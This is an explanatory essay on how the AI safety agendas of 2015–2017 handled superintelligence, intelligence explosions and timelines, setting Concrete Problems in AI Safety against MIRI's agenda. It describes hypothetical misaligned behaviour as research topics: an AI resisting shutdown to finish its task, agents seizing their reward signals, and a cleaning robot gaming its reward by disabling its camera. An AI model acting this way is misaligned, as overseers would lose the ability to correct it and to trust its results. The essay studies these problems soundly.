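# Why the AI Safety Agendas of 2015–2017 Avoided Claims About Superintelligence and Timelines

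## The dispute over superintelligence that the agendas answered

Between 2015 and 2017, several groups of researchers published agendas for AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. The researchers listed technical problems and argued that people should start on them at once. They wrote much less about whether and when machines would surpass human beings altogether, which were the two questions newspapers were then asking about AI. Their reticence is easiest to understand in light of the dispute at the time, in which famous people from outside the field warned of human extinction and many AI researchers answered that this was science fiction.

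The ideas in dispute are older than the agendas. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outperformed the best physicists, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster.

The British statistician I. J. Good described such a system half a century earlier in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. He called the result an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability as AI systems design better AI systems. If a system needs a year to design a successor that works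 twice as fast, the successor needs six months for the next design, the one after that needs three, and the whole infinite series takes two years. This holds only if each new design is no harder than the last, an assumption many critics later disputed.

Good had mixed views about such a machine. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building one early. He also thought it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", according to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the control of very advanced AI. Elsewhere he put the machine's economic value at a million times that of John Maynard Keynes, but added that he could not tell whether that value would be positive or negative.

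An intelligence explosion would be one kind of *discontinuity*, a sudden large jump in AI capability. For example, it would be a discontinuity if translation software went from schoolroom errors to professional quality in a week rather than through ten years of small gains. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, and their debate gave the idea its nickname, "foom".

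*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as human level. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer to one version of the question was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2057. The medians in earlier surveys were between 2035 and 2050.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive such a catastrophe, for example if machines with other aims held power permanently. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the rest could rebuild.

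### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, looked into these questions years before the press did. In 2008 its president commissioned a panel of leading researchers to study long-term AI futures. AAAI's charge to the panel cited Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and asked for a response to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The 25 members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of such fears.

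In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical overall of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They gave no count of opinions and no argument for the scepticism. The group wanted scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and to turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

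The panel still agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the full range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Because the case for that research rests on the complexity of the systems, people can accept it whether they expect an intelligence explosion or find the idea absurd. Some panellists also asked for technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to study how likely its variants were.

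This was an early but only partial separation of the research from the forecast, because the panel still predicted, alongside its recommendation, that the radical outcomes were improbable. The later agendas kept the recommendation and mostly dropped the forecast. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) names the panel as a forerunner and describes itself as a natural continuation of such efforts.

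The experts on the 2009 panel knew their field's record well but were poor guides to its next five years. They met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to deal with the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs stressed that the biologists had faced fast, alarming developments, whereas AI scientists spoke openly of their own progress as somewhat disappointing. In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had at last begun to see and hear. Neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples, had made this possible. Selman noted that researchers had not predicted this success,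 and that many had given up on neural networks before it happened.

### Bostrom's book and the reaction to it

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He described several ways superintelligence might arise, argued that the default result would probably be catastrophic, and examined ways to prevent that. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged the book by far the best work on the subject but found that it hardly settled whether one project could rapidly surpass the rest of the world.

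Much of its fame came from people outside AI research. That August, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter with a warning that The Christian Science Monitor quoted in its headline, *Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'*. He also compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. The physicist Stephen Hawking suggested in late 2014 that advanced AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates wrote a few weeks later that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned, as TechRadar's *Scared of robots* records.

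Newspapers combined these statements with whatever AI news came along. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter in favour of research on making AI robust and beneficial. *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in Popular Science, complained that CNET and the BBC had covered this mild text as a call to protect humanity from machines, without quoting anyone who had worked on it. Selman, who had helped to write the letter, told the article's writer that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". The complaint was fair about the headlines but less fair about the people behind the letter. Musk promptly announced $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The article's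 writer added a note conceding that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence.

### Why many AI researchers objected

Researchers' objections varied considerably in quality. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought the frightening stories confused intelligence with autonomy. In a passage in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that expecting AI to start acting for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Ng drew a similar line between intelligence and sentience in an interview with Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*. This reasoning counters the films, and perhaps Musk's talk of a demon, but it does little to counter Bostrom, whose worry doesn't require a machine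 to become conscious and rebel. In a 2016 submission to the White House, Nate Soares of MIRI described the danger as a system that pursues its programmed goals all too well when those goals differ from the ones its designers had in mind.

More fundamental objections came from computational difficulty. According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, the Brown University computer scientist Michael Littman objected to the idea of runaway intelligence because human-like thinking involves hard computational problems. Many of these are NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every case without slowing down drastically as the problem grows. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in a passage that Brundage quotes that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity that human intelligence may face too, though he said nobody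 could yet make more than an informed guess about whether the wall exists. In the example of the machine that doubles its successor's speed, if each design is also twice as hard as the one before, every generation takes a full year and the explosion becomes steady progress. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down.

Another objection was that superintelligence was too far off to work on yet. The most famous version came from Ng, by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, in an early 2015 interview preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years Mars might have overcrowded colonies full of dying people, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

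Ng claimed that AI that turns evil may be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he did not know how anyone could work on the problem productively so far in advance. A list of concrete, workable problems could answer only the second claim, which could be false even if the first were true. In March 2016 he told Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, that he had no objection to committees on killer robots as long as he did not have to sit on one. But in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he wrote that such fears were already leading policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom" when job losses were the real problem.

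By 2016 this had become something like etiquette. In *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Conn (2016) reports watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticing that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The same speakers then described research on control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems.

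### The fear of hype

Part of the hostility came from the field's own history. Funders had twice lost faith in AI after researchers promised more than they could deliver, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and researchers call these periods AI winters. *AI Winter Sets In* describes the usual sequence, in which inflated promises fail, investors leave, funding dries up and progress stalls. The worry outlasted the agendas. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that scientists feared another winter as carmakers' promises of driverless cars within a few years began to look doubtful.

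Researchers who worked on systems that barely worked heard warnings of doom as hype, because anyone who thinks machines may soon overpower humanity must also think that machines are about to become enormously capable. Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that AI had been a disappointment for many years, that people were grossly overestimating recent progress, and that companies and journalists both liked a story in which AI was almost here.

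The field's professional bodies stated this publicly in 2016, when the White House asked for comments on the future of AI. The White House (2016) received 161 responses, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects the passages on long-term risk. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) special interest group on AI, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He also said that waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism about AI were both harmful. People who overestimate AI use it carelessly where it does not belong, and the disappointment that follows can cause a backlash against research.

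Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and that nobody should curtail research over "false perceptions of threat". He said that successes on narrow tasks, such as the victories at the board game Go by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, had led people to believe, falsely, that AI had general, human-level intelligence. In the same submission he called research on safer and more robust AI urgent and asked for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. AAAI's panel had taken much the same position in 2009, though it had not considered such research very urgent.

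Smith's "most" may be accurate, but AI researchers were clearly divided. In a survey that the White House quoted in its own report that autumn, 80% of the AI researchers who answered expected human-level AI eventually, half gave it at least an even chance by 2040, and most expected it to go on to surpass people. A researcher could believe all that and still doubt an intelligence explosion or a catastrophe, so the survey does not necessarily contradict Smith. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied to the idea that no real expert shared the worry. The FLI letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015), had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it, including those of Bengio and Etzioni as well as Bostrom, Musk and Hawking.

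That was the readership the agendas had to win over. The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- **January 2015:** the FLI open letter on robust and beneficial AI.
- **January 2015:** the research priorities that accompanied the letter, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark (in *AI Magazine* that winter).
- **June 2016:** "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.
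- **October 2016:** "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", the White House report.
- **January 2017:** the Asilomar AI Principles, from a second FLI conference.

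## What the agendas of 2015–2017 left open, and why

People who disagreed about superintelligence were often answering different questions. Ng's remark that evil AI may be hundreds of years away is about when AI will reach some advanced level. Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast capability rises once machines get near that level. Bengio wondered whether there is a ceiling that AI might never get past, and Hawking was talking about how much harm AI could do.

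These questions are largely independent. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and will then improve itself within days, or that it is ten years away and will stall at the level of a competent engineer. AI that never surpassed that level could still do great harm, for example if a million copies of it ran a country's power grid badly.

A *capability-neutral argument* is an argument for safety work whose premises should hold at any level of AI capability and any pace of progress. A fully neutral argument doesn't depend on an answer to any of the four questions. Few of the agendas of 2015–2017 are fully neutral, and they treat the questions they leave open in quite different ways.

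### Four questions, five documents

The FLI open letter of January 2015 fills about a page. The signatories agreed that AI research was progressing steadily, that its effect on society would probably grow, and that researchers should work on making AI do what people want. They gave no date for any level of ability and didn't mention superintelligence. They named the end of disease and poverty as a conceivable benefit, but described the dangers only as "potential pitfalls", which could mean anything from a driverless car misreading a road sign to human extinction. That vagueness is probably part of why Etzioni and Musk could both sign.

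Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were much less reticent in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the letter. The short-term half covers topics such as unemployment, liability for driverless cars and software security, and a reader can accept all of it without any view on advanced AI. The long-term half opens with some researchers' hope of building systems that learn with human-like breadth and outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The three wrote that further research is worth doing now if there is a "non-negligible probability" that these researchers will succeed in the foreseeable future.

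This is weaker than a forecast, but the reader still has to accept something. The paper doesn't estimate the probability. It argues that few people could confidently call it negligible, given the poor record of such predictions, and that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment, just as home insurance makes sense even when a fire is unlikely. However, the argument still depends on timing, because it refers to the "foreseeable future". A reader who shared Ng's view that the danger is centuries away could reject the condition, skip the long-term half and still support everything in the short-term half. The layout, whether or not it was planned this way, made the paper easy for such a reader to endorse.

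The long-term half, which depends on the "if", draws heavily on work by Bostrom and MIRI. It has the same four technical headings as the short-term half: verification, validity, security and control. Under control, one short-term problem is how an automated vehicle should hand over to a human driver. The long-term problem is that a system which picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. The long-term half also covers programs that rewrite themselves repeatedly, agents that seize control of their own reward signals, and sealed "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave outside them.

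"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses very capable AI for pages but does not predict it. The paper leaves the intelligence explosion until the very end, as a possible research topic, and introduces it entirely through quotations. One is from the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and includes the panel's scepticism. Another is from Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, whose organisers had asked whether superintelligences might one day threaten humanity and what research would help to find out. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not answer that question themselves.

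Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, was bolder in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He wrote that it seemed clear that AI would eventually outperform people in essentially every domain. He didn't expect this to happen soon, but he doubted that humanity would keep direct influence over its own future afterward unless people took specific measures to secure it.

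A year later Steinhardt and five others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which contains none of this. The paper sets out five research problems concerning *accidents*, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a flaw in a system's objective, training or design. One of the five is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its *objective function*, the formal measure its designers train it to maximise, in a way that defeats the purpose. For example, a robot with the job of removing visible mess might cover the mess up.

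"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that most public discussion of accidents had been about extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. It takes no position there on how likely the extreme scenarios are. It also doesn't predict when advanced AI will arrive, how suddenly it might come, or how capable it could become.

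"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its problems as likely to become more important as AI advances. It names trends that would make them worse, such as growing autonomy and the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper is very cautious about harm. Its conclusion calls small accidents a concrete threat and larger ones more difficult to gauge. Most of the accidents it describes are domestic, like a broken vase or a wet mop in an electrical socket. The largest harm in its section on side effects is a power cut to a million houses, caused by an agent pressing a button. This example is there only to show a flaw in one mathematical measure of an agent's influence, which would count the button as a single bit because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

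The Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 mentioned superintelligence by name again. Under one of the 23 principles, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities, because there is no consensus. This principle is slightly one-sided, since it rules out assuming that AI will stall below human level but allows assuming that there is no limit at all. Other principles call for strict controls on systems designed to improve themselves recursively, and for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact depends on probability as well as size, so a reader who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible can accept the planning principle without doing anything.

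The table compares the five documents on four claims, one for each question. "Conditional" means the authors treat the claim as a possibility or reason from it without endorsing it, and "silent" means they take no position.

| Document | Advanced AI will come soon | Capability will jump suddenly | AI will surpass people at nearly everything | AI could do catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI open letter (2015) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
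| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Steinhardt | Denied | Conditional | Asserted | Asserted |
| Amodei and colleagues | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Silent | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

Nobody in the table asserted that advanced AI was close or that it would come in a sudden jump, although newspapers often attributed both beliefs to people who worried about AI. Only Steinhardt made assertions on either question, and he was writing for himself. A letter that needs thousands of signatures can't include much about superintelligence, and the Asilomar drafters gave lack of consensus as their reason for caution. The need for consensus is a weaker explanation for *Concrete Problems*, which had only six authors but avoids such claims as fully as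 the letter does.

### MIRI's agenda as a contrast

A few weeks before the FLI letter, MIRI had published an agenda that began with a forecast of superintelligence. In the opening lines, which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) reprints, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein observed that humanity shaped the world through intelligence rather than strength or speed. Barring catastrophe, they thought it clear that AI would one day match or exceed human general intelligence, and likely that superintelligent systems would eventually follow.

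MIRI wrote only "one day," so it was no more specific about timing than Steinhardt was. The main difference from the mainstream agendas is that MIRI made a claim in its second sentence about how capable AI could become, and a reader who rejects that claim has little reason to keep reading.

The premise also affected which problems Soares and Fallenstein chose. One heading in their *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* is "Vingean reflection", the problem of how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself when it can't predict in detail what the successor will do. Another is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner hasn't had time to work out. An engineer who builds speech recognisers has no obvious use for either. Steinhardt, who took AI risk seriously, told MIRI in early 2014 that he didn't think its work on decision theory was likely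 to be relevant to AI safety.

Assumptions about capability also determine what counts as a solution. In MIRI's second agenda, written for machine learning researchers, Taylor et al. (2016) required solutions to work on systems much more capable than any that existed. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. Suppose an engineer stops a cleaning robot from hiding dirt by installing a second camera that the robot doesn't know about. This repair is good enough for a household product, but it fails the standard of Taylor et al. because a cleverer robot would find the camera. Two researchers who expect AI to reach different levels of capability could therefore agree on the exact wording of a problem and still disagree about whether anyone has solved it.

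MIRI later used more restrained language. The agenda reappeared as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, with nearly the same technical headings but no "superintelligence" in the title. In the abstract of the book chapter, Soares and Fallenstein (2017) used the phrase "smarter-than-human machine intelligence" instead and granted that such intelligence might be decades away. They kept the premise, and it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that they changed the wording with academic readers in mind.

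### From Steinhardt's essay to the 2016 paper

Apart from the paper's own statement, the best evidence that the omissions in *Concrete Problems* were deliberate is an essay that Steinhardt, a co-author, had published the year before. He divided it into two questions. Under "ordinary engineering", he asked whether AI deserves the same care as technologies such as bridges. He thought that it did and that machine learning fell well short, for reasons that don't depend on any opinion about superintelligence. Its models are opaque, engineers can't easily split them into parts and check each one, and they can fail badly when the data changes. He cited a program for picking out names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same.

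Under "extraordinary engineering" he asked whether AI needs precautions beyond what other fields consider normal. He counted only risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. A system that hurts a few people creates a legal liability, he wrote, but perhaps shouldn't motivate a major effort. He still tentatively answered yes. He thought each risk he could name, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or a powerful AI with too narrow a goal, was unlikely, but that the combined risk might be large. He also suspected that so many near misses might point to some underlying reason why AI is risky.

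He ended that part with four reasons why AI may be harder to control than other things people build:

- It may act like an agent, with so many possible actions that people can't easily predict how it will pursue a goal.
- It will presumably learn from experience and run much faster than a human mind, so its abilities may change too rapidly for the usual process of trial and error.
- It will act in an open-ended world. A safe bridge has to do a few things, such as not fall down, and engineers can check for them by measuring properties like tensile strength. Nobody has a short list of that kind for general AI.
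- It acquires knowledge more easily than values. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions and can notice the error, but the world may never correct a system that has learned the wrong goal.

Some of this survives in *Concrete Problems*. Agent-like behaviour and the open-ended world turn up, in milder form, among the trends that make accidents more likely. The fragile models became one of the five problems, the one about systems that meet unfamiliar conditions. The following points disappeared:

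- **The bar of global catastrophe.** An accident in the 2016 sense can be any size, down to a broken vase. Steinhardt had doubted that harm to a few people justified a major effort.
- **The prediction that AI will eventually outperform people in essentially every domain,** along with the doubt about humanity's influence over its future.
- **The warning that capability may change too fast for trial and error.**
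- **The claim that values are harder to learn than knowledge.** Steinhardt considered this fundamental, and not just a shortcoming of the methods of the day. The 2016 authors discussed wrong objectives at length without saying that the difficulty is permanent.
- **Harms other than accidents,** such as unemployment and deliberate attacks. The authors said that they strongly supported work on security and economics, and left it to others.

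The most important omission is the warning about trial and error. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposes experiments on existing systems, which are a form of trial and error. If abilities can change faster than people can test them, someone has to explain why results from weak systems will still apply after the change. The paper didn't have to address this problem because it made no claim about speed.

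Steinhardt's essay is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the co-authors hid their real views to suit a sceptical audience. He wrote it for the same audience, saying that his main readers were other researchers, and still included the catastrophe argument. But a paper by six people from several institutions is a different kind of document, and some of the co-authors may have disagreed with him. At least one of them, Paul Christiano, knew the argument well, since Steinhardt thanked him for comments on a draft of the essay.

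Amodei knew the stronger case too, and in 2013 he didn't find it very convincing. That October he and Steinhardt met Yudkowsky, MIRI's then executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the summary of the meeting that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces because it maximises their number instead of human happiness. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that this class of failure seemed implausible to them.

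So part of the silence probably reflects real disagreement with MIRI. By July 2017, though, Amodei no longer sounded dismissive of the extreme outcome. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why a sufficiently powerful AI, with safety handled badly enough, couldn't destroy humanity. He rejected MIRI's view that this was the default outcome and thought things would quite possibly turn out fine, but he called it a tail risk that people should take seriously. When Wiblin asked whether people might be overstating the risks, Amodei compared safety work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

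### Three motives

The best-documented motive is precision, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* states it. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that it was essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research. Amodei told Wiblin that the AI safety community had talked about advanced AI in very abstract terms, such as its utility function and its incentives, and that he sensed many implicit assumptions that nobody was discussing.

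MIRI's work was mathematics, and in one sense more precise than anything about cleaning robots. Amodei and Olah seem to have wanted a different kind of precision, in which a claim about failure would concern a particular existing system and a particular objective. That is a good reason to start with examples like a robot breaking a vase, but it doesn't show that the extreme scenarios are unlikely, and neither of them claimed it did. When Olah announced the paper, he described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems", which places most of the importance of this deliberately practical work in the future.

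Amodei had a related reason for avoiding the word "superintelligence". He told Wiblin that he preferred "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, because nobody knows whether a machine will "rocket past human level". But in the same answer he said that AGI would definitely come eventually, and the 2016 paper has no such statement. His uncertainty about how fast and how far AI would advance can explain why he and his co-authors left out an intelligence explosion, but not why they left out things he believed.

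Amodei himself stressed the empirical feedback loop more than any other motive. Two months after the paper came out, in a discussion with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that Conn recorded, he said that he wasn't denying that people might eventually face the extreme scenarios, and that he was glad someone was thinking about them. He described his difference with the people who worried about those scenarios as "more tactical". In the feedback loop, a researcher suspects that a system has some problem, tests it, finds one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. He said that science had benefited a lot from this loop, and that nobody can run it on a system that doesn't exist yet.

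He made the same point to Wiblin a year later and called the approach an explicit strategy. He wanted to connect short-term and long-term safety, which many people treated as rival topics, by finding conceptually general problems, studying them on present systems, and updating the techniques as systems became more powerful. He admitted that short-term work might fail to generalise. He also thought very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own that the paper didn't cover, and he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance.

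Steinhardt had argued for something similar in January 2014, in a conversation with Muehlhauser of which MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary. He recommended thinking of a sliding scale from present systems to those of a few decades later, and solving the easier problems first. Muehlhauser objected that a strongly self-improving AI was a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because nobody could test it, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. This didn't persuade Steinhardt to start with the harder problems, but one of the four reasons in his own essay the following year was similar to Muehlhauser's objection. That reason had disappeared again by 2016.

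They also disagreed about timelines. Steinhardt said that whether AI was 20 or 100 years away, he could point to the next fundamental problem and work on that. Muehlhauser was astonished, and said that if AI was more than 150 years away, safety work done now would probably be irrelevant and people should perhaps work on biosecurity instead. Steinhardt then conceded that some estimate should affect which field a person enters, though not which problems they work on once they are there. This is a sensible position, but it supports neutrality about timelines only for choosing projects within AI safety. Someone deciding whether to enter or fund the field probably needs an estimate.

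The third motive was to win over sceptical colleagues, though the evidence for it is more scattered. Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers had been confused about AI safety. They largely thought it was about machines malevolently rising up against their creators, and even those who didn't worried that talk of safety would feed such fears. He found this silly, since people can make systems more reliable without preying on anyone's fears. He thought researchers shouldn't make every other word "AGI", and that they couldn't really study AGI while nobody could build one. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet, and he said he had been trying to change that with *Concrete Problems*.

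Persuasion was therefore one of his aims, by the account he gave a year after the paper. In the transcript of the 2013 meeting that MIRI published, Amodei had already told Yudkowsky that academics would take up a problem if someone explained in plain English what it was and why they should care. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before he could hand it over. The 2016 paper appears to take the approach Amodei described.

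A few months later, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser even more directly that he would motivate AI safety by pointing to the bad results of poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. According to MIRI's record, he said that people could see the basic case for safety work without accepting MIRI's uncommon views about self-improving AI. He offered himself as an example of someone who didn't hold all of those views but still thought the problem very important. He found this basic case sufficient, and it was also easier to persuade others with.

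The records don't show that the six authors removed the catastrophe argument *in order to* persuade sceptics. That motive is a fairly strong inference from Steinhardt's advice and Amodei's later remarks, but they are only two of the six. There is less support for a further guess, that Google or OpenAI wanted a paper that wouldn't alarm the public. Olah's announcement fits this guess, since it opens by saying that AI will probably be overwhelmingly beneficial, but the authors wrote much the same in the paper and may simply have believed it.

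Muehlhauser saw a drawback in the practical framing before anyone had tried it at scale. He had drafted a similar pitch, under the name "trustworthy autonomous programs", and some people disliked it because they expected it to attract work of little value. MIRI's workshops had given him some evidence for this worry. He said researchers who approached its puzzles as interesting mathematics could spend all day very close to the real problem and produce nothing useful for solving it. The people who contributed most kept asking how an AI would use the result. If he was right, researchers who never hear about the distant goal may choose the wrong version of a nearby problem. His evidence came from abstract logic, though, where researchers have only the goal to help them judge which puzzles matter. Experiments on real systems at least show whether a method works on those systems.

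Amodei chose work that would be worth doing even if the distant goal turned out to be irrelevant. Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, reports him as saying that safety research should be valuable as machine learning in its own right, partly because this keeps it grounded. Kaufman asked why anyone would need altruistic reasons to do this research, since companies also want systems that do what people intend. Amodei replied that work on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more valuable in the long run, so people will tend to invest too little in it. He added that the work matters more the sooner AGI might come, and that the risk is much higher if AGI turns out to need only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. His case for doing more of this work than the field would do anyway therefore depended on its long-run value and, to some extent, on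 when AGI would arrive. The paper gives no date for AGI, and about the long run it offers only a general expectation that these problems will grow.

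## The argument that the same failures occur at every level of capability

Amodei's own reasons for safety work leaned on the long run, but he and his co-authors also had an argument for colleagues with no opinion about the long run. It starts from the fact that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues spread this argument over several sections. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

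1. Designers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it an objective function that captures their intentions imperfectly.
2. The system optimises the objective function as written, not the intention behind it.
3. Where the two differ, the system can cause harm that nobody intended.
4. None of this depends on how capable the system is.
5. So the problem deserves work now, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

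The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a failure could occur at every level of capability and still be too trivial to study, or be one that each designer can fix alone by choosing a better objective. Amodei and colleagues considered the idea that designers just need to be more competent, and replied that bad objectives have general causes. For example, if a robot sees only part of an office, any reward based on what it sees is a partial measure of how clean the office is, however careful the designer was. Research on a cause that many systems share can help all of them. Amodei and colleagues said less about whether the failures are too trivial to study, and most of the argument's problems come from that possibility.

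### The cleaning robot's five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its objective doesn't mention vases.
- *Reward hacking:* the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight:* the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object it finds.
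- *Safe exploration:* the robot tries out mopping strategies, and one of them involves a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift:* the robot learned its job in an office, and the same habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

Only side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can occur even when the objective is perfect. In the 2016 discussion that Conn recorded, Amodei compared a system that is still learning to a child who has a sound way of learning about the world but has never touched a stove. The first premise therefore has to cover designers' imperfect control over what a system learns, as well as over what they ask of it.

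The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably don't persist equally as systems become more capable. A system with more general knowledge has less need to learn by experiment that it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and a current language model can explain the danger. Reward hacking is a better test of the argument, because greater ability also helps a system find loopholes in its reward function.

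### Reward hacking at four levels

The cleaning robot has several ways to cheat besides switching off its camera. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans, it can make more messes. If the designer notices that robots which clean well use a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach consumption, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

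Even this example assumes a little capability, because the robot has to be able to find the trick. The robot isn't dangerous, since its owner will see the dirty floor and complain to the manufacturer. Amodei and colleagues conceded that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and thought this might explain why so few people had studied the problem.

An advertising system can go wrong without finding a trick. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes an algorithm that displays popular ads in larger type. An ad that gets a brief burst of clicks is enlarged, attracts more clicks because it is larger, and stays on top permanently. The designers wanted clicks to show which ads were useful, but clicks now mostly reflect the size of the type, so the measure no longer serves its purpose, as with the bleach. This example adds the assumption that the system's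 output changes the data people later use to judge it, and does so for a large audience at once.

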